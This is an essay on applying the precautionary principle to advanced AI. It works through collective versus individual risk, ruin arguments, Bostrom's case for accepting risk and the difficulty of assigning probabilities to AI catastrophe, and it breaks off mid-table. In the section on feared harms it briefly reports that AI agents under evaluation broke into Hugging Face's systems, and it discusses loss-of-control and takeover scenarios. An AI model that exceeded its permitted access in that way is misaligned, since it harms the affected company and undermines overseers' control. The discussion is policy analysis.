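# The Precautionary Principle and the Governance of Advanced AI

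## The precautionary standard and the argument for applying it to advanced AI

A precautionary principle is any rule under which people may or must act against a serious threat before there is scientific proof of harm. Versions differ over how serious the threat must be, how much evidence is enough and what should happen next. German scientists and officials worked out the first explicit version in the 1970s, when forests were dying and nobody yet knew how much air pollution was to blame. They called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of foresight, and it entered the German Clean Air Act of 1974. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 study of fourteen hazards, lists later treaties that use similar language, on subjects from the ozone layer to climate change and genetically modified organisms. Many people now want governments to take the same approach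 to advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and the more powerful successors that developers are trying to build.

### Acting before the proof is in

Much of the appeal of precaution comes from hazards that governments left alone for too long, and asbestos is the usual example. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said that ten people had been working in the room when he started there and that he was the only one still alive, but nobody checked his account. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter of the same study, traces the warnings through the following decades. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government inquiry in 1930 found lung disease in two-thirds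 of workers with twenty years or more in the trade. Dust controls followed in 1931, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years. Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, when researchers expected asbestos to kill between 250,000 and 400,000 people in the European Union over the next 35 years.

Part of the delay was ordinary neglect. But waiting for proof is a bad policy even for a conscientious regulator, because asbestos cancers appear twenty to forty years after exposure. Factories kept improving their dust controls, so at any given date few people had worked under the current conditions long enough to fall ill, and studies of them looked reassuring. By the time the studies clearly showed harm, a new rule was too late to help the workers in them.

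Britain made the same mistake in reasoning with BSE, or mad cow disease. The government reassured the public by citing the absence of evidence of harm when nobody was looking for any. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the cases together, treats this as a classic instance of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

The fourteen cases are limited as evidence because all of them are hazards that governments once wrongly thought harmless. The agency invited industry representatives to supply cases of needless precaution, but this produced no suitable example. An American publication had listed about 25 supposed cases, but the people who recommended it did not accept an invitation to contribute the strongest half dozen to the study. The study therefore documents the harm that waiting can cause, but it can't be used to estimate how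 often early warnings turn out to be right.

### Rio and Wingspread

Two short texts have become the standard statements of the principle, and the distance between them is large.

The older version of the precautionary standard is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", nobody may use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The principle mostly rules out one reason for delay, so a government does not violate it by declining to act because the measure costs too much or because the damage would be small and temporary. Each state applies the principle only as far as its capabilities allow.

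The other text came out of a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation, attended by 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers, treaty negotiators and activists. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), goes much further than Rio. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible. In such cases "precautionary measures should be taken", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The statement does not mention cost-effectiveness. Those proposing an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof", and the decision has to be open and democratic and to consider every alternative, including not going ahead. However, only the participants agreed to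 this statement, whereas governments agreed to Rio.

Reversing the burden of proof means that a product stays off the market until its maker shows, to some standard, that it is safe, whereas ordinarily it stays on the market until its opponents show, to some standard, that it is harmful. Critics have often read the reversal as a demand that developers prove safety with absolute certainty, which nobody could do, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats that reading as a common misconception. Where the burden falls affects research as well as sales, because a maker whose product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise has a good reason not to investigate its risks.

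Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes a weak idea from a strong one. The weak idea is that acting on thin evidence can be acceptable when a lot is at stake. The strong idea is that society has reason to prevent a potentially very harmful activity unless someone has shown that its risks are not too serious. The Rio Declaration is close to the weak idea and the Wingspread Statement is close to the strong one. Under either idea, a usable rule needs what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls a tripod: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Unlike "better safe than sorry", the rule "If animal tests suggest (knowledge) that an additive causes cancer (harm), keep it out of food (precaution)" is complete because it has all three.

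### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

The case for precaution depends on where regulators' existing method for handling ordinary dangers fails. Decision theorists have terms for describing these limits.

A choice involves *risk*, in their sense, when people know both the possible outcomes and the probabilities. Suppose an insurer has long records for a type of house and one in every thousand burns down each year. That is risk. It allows the insurer to work out an *expected value*: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then add up the results over all outcomes. If a fire destroys £200,000 of property, the expected loss for one house in one year is

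(1/1,000 × £200,000) + (999/1,000 × £0) = £200.

Cost-benefit analysis ranks policies by doing the same sum with larger numbers.

Under *deep uncertainty*, people can list the main outcomes but have no well-founded, precise probabilities for them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding a chemical might save it, or the lake might recover by itself, or it might die whatever anyone does. Scientists hold all three opinions, and there is no good way to say how likely each is to be right, so the expected value of adding the chemical can't be calculated. People in this position usually know something about the probabilities, for instance that one outcome is less likely than another, but not by how much. Planners of Dutch flood defences deal with deep uncertainty by looking for preparations that would work in many different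 futures, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments prepare for AI emergencies in the same way.

*Ignorance* is worse because the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete. CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were chemically inert and less hazardous in the usual ways than the substances they replaced. Nobody proposed a mechanism by which they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. An assessor in 1960 would therefore not have listed an ozone hole as a possible outcome, even with a low probability.

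### A rule for action, a standard of evidence, a procedure

People who say they favour precaution may mean quite different things by it. For example, a regulator might be assessing a new pesticide that has had some worrying results in animal tests.

If precaution is a rule for action, it determines, or helps determine, what the regulator should do. One candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher David Resnik proposes a milder rule, under which the regulator takes reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats.

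If the precautionary principle is a standard of evidence, it governs what a regulator should accept as a basis for deciding. Scientists normally guard against false positives, since a false claim, once accepted, distorts later work. A regulator may have more reason to fear a false negative, in which a dangerous product passes as safe, and may reasonably accept more false alarms to avoid it. Toxicologists routinely apply similar caution when they take the dose that proved acceptable in animals and usually divide it by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people. Until they have better information, they act as if people might be a hundred times more sensitive than rats, even though they don't believe this is so.

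As a procedure, precaution determines who must prove what, who takes part in the decision, and which arguments count. Wingspread's burden of proof is procedural in this sense, and so is Rio on one common reading, as a rule that not yet being certain is not an acceptable argument for doing nothing.

Someone can accept one of these without accepting the others. For example, they might want regulators to err towards false alarms and developers to produce the safety evidence, but reject the idea that decisions should be based on the worst case.

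### Advanced AI and the harms people fear

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe general-purpose AI systems that write software, answer graduate-level science questions and, as agents, carry out tasks on computers with little human oversight. Their evidence predates December 2025, and the systems have improved a great deal since. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were tied for first on a leading index of capabilities, and the commentator Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. The feared catastrophes fall roughly into misuse, loss of control and a slow loss of human influence. Misuse chiefly means using AI to attack computer systems or to make biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably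 direct or stop an autonomous system. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises a United Nations panel's findings on the breach. Humans could also lose influence slowly, without any such event. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, compares this to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes but which becomes possible as the system loses resilience year after year, until some shock sets it off. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately among six commonly discussed catastrophic risks from AI.

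The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, reprinted in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement did not say how likely extinction was. This uncertainty leaves governments in what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to count the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

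Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and prominent critic of the precautionary principle, has written that some of the most difficult cases involve large benefits and a catastrophic worst outcome whose probability cannot be specified. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics project at the University of Texas, counts AI among these cases.

### The argument in six premises

The argument for treating advanced AI in a precautionary way has no canonical author. Set out in full, it goes like this:

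1. The harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on everyone together.
2. No one can give that catastrophe a well-founded probability.
3. The damage is credible, irreversible and without known bound.
4. No one can insure against it or compensate the victims.
5. There is an alternative, holding development back, whose own worst case is tolerable.
6. When premises 1 to 5 hold, the worst case should decide.

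Therefore governments should restrict the development of advanced AI until its developers have shown it to be safe.

Premises 2 and 3 are meant to rule out the usual response to a danger, which is to compare its expected loss with the expected benefits. That comparison requires both a probability and a size for the loss. Under premise 2, there is no well-founded probability to use, and under premise 3, no one can put a limit on the size. The word "well-founded" matters because many people do offer probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and the claim is that those estimates lack adequate support. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives some of the reasons, including a lack of historical data and the fact that some parties know much more than others.

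The premises about shared harm and insurance answer another reply, that societies live with terrible accidents all the time. Societies can do so when the losses, like those from house fires, strike a few people in any one year and the rest can help to pay. A *collective risk* is one whose harm, if it comes, strikes a whole population at once from a common cause, so nobody is left unharmed to pay. The argument also needs the premise that there is a tolerable alternative, because if every available option, including restraint, could end in catastrophe, a rule of avoiding the worst case would give no direction.

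Most of this argument about AI has a precedent in the work of the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who in 2006 used John Rawls's ideas to specify when maximin is a reasonable rule. Gardiner's conditions are that probabilities are unavailable or very insecure, that the options maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes, that the threats are realistic, and that the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves. The AI argument adds the claims about collective harm and insurance. It omits the condition about gains, unless "tolerable" in premise 5 is meant to cover it. Omitting or assuming that condition is a large step for a technology that might cure diseases.

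The argument also differs from a more familiar version of the principle. In Vredenburgh's rough statement of that version, a decision-maker should not choose a policy that has a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. It could therefore support a ban on powerful AI only if the probability of extinction were high enough. The six premises set no such threshold, because they address the case in which nobody can say whether the probability is high or low. The conclusion adopts Wingspread's burden of proof and, like Wingspread, does not specify how much proof of safety would be enough.

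## Collective and individual risk

Premise 1 is that an AI catastrophe would strike everyone together. This matters only if a shared danger is worse than the same amount of danger spread over people separately, so the way to test the premise is to compare these two cases with everything else held equal.

Suppose 10,000 people live on an island. In one case each of them runs a 1% risk of dying this year, and the risks are independent, so one islander's death says nothing about anyone else's. In the other case there is a 1% chance that something kills all of them at once. Each islander's own risk is the same either way, and so is the expected number of deaths, which is 100. The spread of outcomes is very different. Statisticians measure it by the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical outcome lies from the average:

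Independent risks: √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10 deaths

Shared risk: 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 995 deaths

The island will almost certainly lose between 70 and 130 people if the risks are independent. If the risk is shared, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does.

### Recovery and ruin

If a hundred people in a population of 10,000 die separately, the other 9,900 can raise the orphans, take over the jobs and find out what went wrong, but a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to do so. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their whole version of the principle on this difference in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads and can't be reversed, which they call ruin, after the gambler who loses all his money and can't keep playing. In their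 view, destroying all of something is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. They let precaution decide only where ruin is possible, and leave vaccination and small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management.

Proponents of the precautionary principle distinguish individual from collective risk, which lets them answer the complaint that a cautious person could never cross the road. Pedestrians who misjudge the traffic kill only themselves, and their deaths don't lead others to make the same mistake. If anything, other pedestrians become more careful. People learn what is dangerous from local failures like these, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

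Recovery, though, depends on people outside the disaster. If the island belongs to a country of 60 million, losing it would ruin the islanders but not the country. So this reason applies with full force only when everyone is at risk, and its strength varies for smaller shared disasters.

Ruin also behaves differently when people run the risk again and again. If every year brings an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5% a year this comes to

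1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39% over a century.

If each exposure carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin, a figure that Taleb and colleagues use, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures. Individual deaths also add up, but births offset them. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, a plainer version of the argument on Read's website, compares repeated exposure to jumping off a two-storey building, which will kill anyone who does it often enough.

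However, ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. If the 0.5% risk fell by a tenth every year, the total chance of ruin over all future time would be just under 5%. The argument is therefore much stronger against a practice that will continue indefinitely at constant risk than against a temporary period of danger, and people disagree about which of these the development of advanced AI resembles.

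Taleb and colleagues also make what seems to me a different kind of mistake. They treat the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

Counting extinction as an infinite harm gives no way to rank the options if restraint also carries some chance of extinction. The case for treating total loss as special needs only the claim that losing everyone is far worse than scaling up a partial loss would suggest.

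### Consent to a shared risk

Another reason for treating the two cases differently is that nobody can opt out of a collective risk. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) concede to critics that good decisions don't always put safety ahead of gains, since heroes, for example, have good reasons to take great risks. On their account, precaution becomes obligatory when people impose a risk on others who have not consented to it. In an example they borrow from the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur, playing Russian roulette with your own head may be fine if you think it's worth it, but playing it with someone else's is wrong, however much anybody stands to gain and even if the chance of killing them is one in many millions.

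Consent does not fully distinguish the island's two cases, because a factory could also impose independent 1% risks on its neighbours without asking them. The cases differ in whether individuals can opt out. When risks are separate, one person can refuse the drug or leave the job while another accepts. Nobody can accept a risk of human extinction only for themselves, or avoid it by moving elsewhere.

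A strict requirement for everyone's consent would give each person on Earth a veto. It would also rule out driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar avoid this by making precaution a political principle that societies weigh against their other goals. It then requires a legitimate public decision instead of individual consent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reach a similar view about regulation in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They argue that companies can experiment with limits on acceptable risk, but that regulators are the most legitimate people to set them.

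### How safety regulators separate the two

Regulators of chemical plants have distinguished between individual and collective risk for decades. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains its limits on both. *Individual risk* is the chance that a particular person dies, which HSE limited to 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. *Societal risk* is the chance that one accident kills many people. HSE regarded the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year.

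A site can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a plant has 500 neighbours and releases a cloud of poisonous gas once in 2,500 years on average. The cloud kills 50 people, and which 50 depends on the wind. Each neighbour's risk is

1/2,500 × 50/500 = 1/25,000 a year,

comfortably inside the individual limit. But the accident is twice as frequent as the societal limit allows.

Engineers show societal risk on an F-N curve, which plots the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people against N. If the island's risks recur every year, the independent deaths appear as about a hundred separate accidents a year at N = 1 and none at higher values. The shared risk appears as a flat line at one accident per hundred years, from N = 1 to N = 10,000. Adding up the heights at every value of N gives the expected number of deaths per year, which is 100 in both cases. The curve also shows how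 those deaths are distributed across accidents, which the expected value leaves out.

HSE's figure came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk from these installations just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums, so nobody should extrapolate it to human extinction. But HSE accepts in its guide that society rejects some risks because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood".

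AI companies have mostly not set limits of this kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually define capability levels that trigger safeguards, without stating how likely or severe a harm they would accept. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse limits on expected harm. This would be clearer, but a limit on expected harm alone can't distinguish the island's two cases. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold may instead combine several pairs of likelihood and severity, which would allow a stricter limit on the largest accidents.

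### The case for counting deaths equally

A death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not others die too. If a government with a fixed budget spends more on preventing a hundred expected deaths in one disaster than on preventing a hundred scattered ones, it will save fewer people on average.

Standard cost-benefit analysis values removing either danger equally, because it adds up what people would pay to reduce their own risks, and each islander's own risk is 1% in both cases. At HSE's 2001 figure of about £1 million for preventing one death, removing either danger would be worth £100 million. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, prove that cost-benefit analysis and several other common measures of welfare place no extra weight on catastrophe. Measures that count each further death in the same event as worse than the last do give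 it extra weight.

Giving extra weight to multiple deaths can conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney demonstrated in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Take two people and two policies. Under one policy, the first person dies for certain and the second is safe. Under the other, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies. The second looks fairer, but it brings a 25% chance that both people die, so anyone who is averse to multiple deaths should prefer the first. On an island of 10,000 people, the same aversion would favour picking a hundred people to die for certain over giving everyone an independent 1% risk, because that fixes the death toll. Keeney proved that if a ranking of policies depends only on the number of deaths and also favours fair individual risks, it must favour gambles over certain losses of the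 same average size.

This is a serious problem for aversion to catastrophe as a universal rule, but less of one for premise 1. As Adler and colleagues point out, Keeney's conflict arises when a policy makes independent risks more equal. The island's risks are already equal in both of the original cases, so someone can prefer the scattered deaths there without giving up any fairness between individuals, provided that their ranking considers who bears the risk as well as how many die. They would still have to choose between fairness and avoiding catastrophe in the two-person case.

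The economist Marc Fleurbaey has suggested that fairness may be a reason to reduce independent risks before shared ones, because if everyone lives or everyone dies, nobody ends up worse off than anyone else. Few people would find this comforting when the shared risk is extinction, since equality is worth little if nobody survives to enjoy it.

Surveys don't settle the question. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a 1982 test of Keeney's problem, asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life with independent risks adding up to one expected death, and most respondents showed aversion to catastrophe. Adler and colleagues cite three later studies, one of them on rail safety, in which the public did not support paying more to prevent deaths in large accidents. But a rail crash does not end a society, and someone who values all rail deaths equally might still think that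 human extinction would involve a loss beyond the deaths.

### Bostrom's argument for accepting the risk

If there is no such further loss, people might reasonably accept a large collective risk for a large enough personal gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations to later work. He objects to comparisons with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

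His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, average life expectancy goes up as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

If the gain were only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is typically a few years, or longer if the risk starts high and safety improves slowly. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

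This calculation does not distinguish between collective and individual risk. A 10% chance that everyone dies together has the same effect on each person's life expectancy as if each person had a separate operation with a 10% death rate. Bostrom's model assumes that shared risks deserve no special weight, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

The surgical comparison also leaves out consent. A patient decides for himself, but launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including those who refuse. People's interests also differ. Suppose a successful launch gave everyone 20 more years of life. Someone with 5 years left would gain years on average at any risk of death below 80%, while a child with 70 years left would gain only at risks below about 22%. At a risk between those levels, a launch would lengthen the older person's expected life and shorten the child's.

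Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that people care about more than how long they live. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that the calculation isolates one part of ethics and that a complete view would add others. That is a fair defence of the model, but it means that the 97% is only a break-even point for life expectancy. At that level of risk, people would be trading 40 fairly secure years for a 3% chance of 1,400, and most would surely decline. Bostrom allows for this kind of caution in his later models and still finds that high risks are often worth taking. The mathematician Olle Häggström is unpersuaded, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from a successful launch than most people do.

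Bostrom establishes that holding AI back also harms people. Whether the number harmed could justify a risk to everyone depends largely on what else would be lost besides existing people's years of life.

### Which AI harms are collective

Many harms from AI are individual. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) arranges AI harms by scope, from harm to particular people up to threats to civilisation, and cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. A faulty diagnosis is a simple case of individual harm, and a hospital can plan for its expected cost. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses the illustration of a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

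Planning becomes harder when many hospitals use the same model, because one flaw can affect all their patients. Suppose 10,000 patients each have a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis, and let ρ be the correlation between any two patients' errors, where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 means that they always occur together. The standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 9,999ρ)).

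With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is about 10, as on the island. A correlation of just 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any one hospital, raises it to about 100, and ρ = 1 raises it to 995. Such correlation also makes losses difficult to insure. Kasirzadeh describes how errors can then spread further as other systems build on one model's flawed output and amplify them.

Even a perfectly correlated failure need not be total. Doctors can switch the model off, and people who never consulted it are unharmed. Premise 1 is true of human extinction or a permanent, worldwide loss of control, but not of most of the harms AI has caused so far. An argument that relies on this premise can't justify restricting AI because of faulty diagnoses, however many there are.

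Kasirzadeh's main distinction makes this boundary less clear. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. None of these would end civilisation alone, but together they leave it unable to withstand a shock it would once have survived.

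In such a case, the individual and local harms are the early stages of the collective one. A regulator who assessed each harm separately would find a limited, recoverable loss and leave it to ordinary risk management. Yet scattered losses are tolerable because unaffected people can repair the damage, and the accumulating harms erode their capacity to do so.

Taleb and colleagues worry less about small shocks. They observe that a coffee cup survives millions of minor earthquakes because the tremors don't add up, although one big earthquake would break it. They think most things that have lasted are like this, but they warn that some actions that look local have systemic effects. The disagreement is therefore about whether societies recover fully between AI-related disruptions. Kasirzadeh's scenario can't show that they don't, because it is a thought experiment.

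Visible failures may be a poor guide to collective risk. Vredenburgh, who applies the distinction between collective and individual risk to precaution, notes that before the financial crisis banks short of cash could borrow from other banks, so their difficulties did not lead to stricter rules even as reserves across the system fell. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a shock. Nobody has yet developed an equivalent for the social systems that AI might weaken.

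## Hazards without established probabilities

Premise 2 is that no one can give an AI catastrophe a well-founded probability. Many people still offer estimates, and some make headlines, such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, from September 2026. A useful first step in testing the premise is to examine what supports the probabilities that nearly everyone accepts.

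### Frequencies, models and track records

The best support for a probability estimate is a long record of similar cases. A motor insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is never one correct class. An insurer who chose a different group of drivers might get an estimate that differed by about 20%, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums.

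When no such record exists, a tested model can sometimes serve instead. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The estimate is trustworthy because the system is purely physical and scientists can check the parts of the model separately.

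The remaining possible basis for a probability is the judgement of a forecaster with a good track record. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent twenty years studying forecasts, largely of geopolitical events, and people who are unusually good at forecasting are now known as superforecasters. A forecaster with a record like that doesn't need to explain every probability she gives.

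A forecaster's good record on ordinary events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If the true probability of some disaster is one in a million, G overstates it ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be confident that F is better using one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion using another.

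Those totals are so large because most events in the example are ordinary, and F and G forecast ordinary events equally well. If both forecast the same set of events, all with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, about a thousand forecasts would be enough to tell them apart. Exaggeration of rare risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but nobody has a thousand settled forecasts of anything resembling human extinction.

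### Keynes's uncertainty and Friedman's reply

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risks that people can measure and uncertainties that they can't. John Maynard Keynes took a similar view in 1937. He wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" on questions such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King extend this view to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots", which they think people can discuss only through stories.

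Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, rejects Milton Friedman's reply to Knight that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, whatever people say about it. On Friedman's view, New Yorkers may insist that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they show that they think one unlikely by taking the subway to work.

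According to the *Dutch book* argument, someone whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bookmaker sells two tickets. One pays £100 if copper costs more in twenty years than it does today, and the other pays £100 if it doesn't. A customer who has never compared her two opinions might pay £50 for the first ticket and £60 for the second. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the customer is certain to lose £10. If her prices add up to less than £100 and she will also sell at them, the bookmaker can buy both tickets from her, and she again loses whatever happens. She avoids a certain loss only if her prices add up to exactly £100, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 1.

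She could also decline some bets. Suppose she will pay up to £20 for the first ticket, will sell it only for £60 or more, and will neither buy nor sell at prices in between. If she sets matching limits for the second ticket, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her, and she doesn't have to settle on one probability.

Phillips-Robins replies that real decisions don't allow this. A pedestrian at a crossing either crosses or stays put. A government that does nothing about a possible catastrophe has also made a choice, and it will be worse off if it chose badly.

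This argument is right about choices, but it establishes much less about probabilities. A woman who takes the subway reveals only that she thinks an attack is unlikely enough to accept the risk, which could mean one in a million or one in a billion. Very different probabilities can also be coherent. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance, and its absence 99.9%, is as protected from a guaranteed betting loss as someone who says 20% and 80%, so the Dutch book argument gives a regulator no reason to believe one over the other.

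The philosopher Jon Elster made the same complaint, arguing that one could surely press a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer. Phillips-Robins responds that the remedy for poor estimates is better estimates, and that people who rely on a precautionary rule are prone to the same biases as people who estimate. That advice is sensible where there is evidence for a better estimate.

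He has a stronger point against supporters of precaution who want to act only on plausible threats. They have to say how plausible a threat must be, and the right level presumably varies with the threat. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Anyone who can set thresholds like these is already using probabilities and might as well do a full benefit-cost analysis.

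Phillips-Robins proposes amending Circular A-4, the US government's guide to regulatory analysis, so that agencies put numbers on catastrophic risks. Where the result depends on an uncertain estimate of a tiny chance of an enormous loss, agencies would also have to make a convincing case in words. So even he would not base the decision on the number alone. His criticism does not refute Premise 2, which is only that the probability is not well-founded, but governments still have to choose what to do.

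### A range from 0.1% to 20%

People who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range, although a wide one leaves them in deep uncertainty.

Suppose the probability of some AI catastrophe lies between 0.1% and 20%. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that the loss would be £10 trillion, and that a proposed safety rule would cost £200 billion and halve the probability. The expected loss that the rule prevents is

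At 0.1%: 0.001 × ½ × £10 trillion = £5 billion

At 20%: 0.20 × ½ × £10 trillion = £1 trillion

The rule is very poor value at one end of the range and very good value at the other. It breaks even at 4%, and the range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below that. The range is precise enough for some other decisions. A measure with the same effect would be worth taking anywhere in the range if it cost £3 billion, and nowhere in the range if it cost £2 trillion.

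Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on which middle is used. The rule passes at the midpoint between 0.1% and 20%, which is about 10%. It fails at the geometric mean, a common choice when estimates differ by factors of ten or more, which is √(0.001 × 0.2), or about 1.4%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasting, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and warned that mean values are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. A weighted average would work if somebody knew how much weight each value in the range deserved, but then the probability would be well-founded.

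### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Two recent studies give the most detailed figures for AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each kind of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers predictions that experts, superforecasters and members of the public made in May and June 2026.

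The older figures come from a 2022 forecasting tournament and a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of the survey's questions, about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
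| Experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | By 2030 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with cost-effective safeguards |
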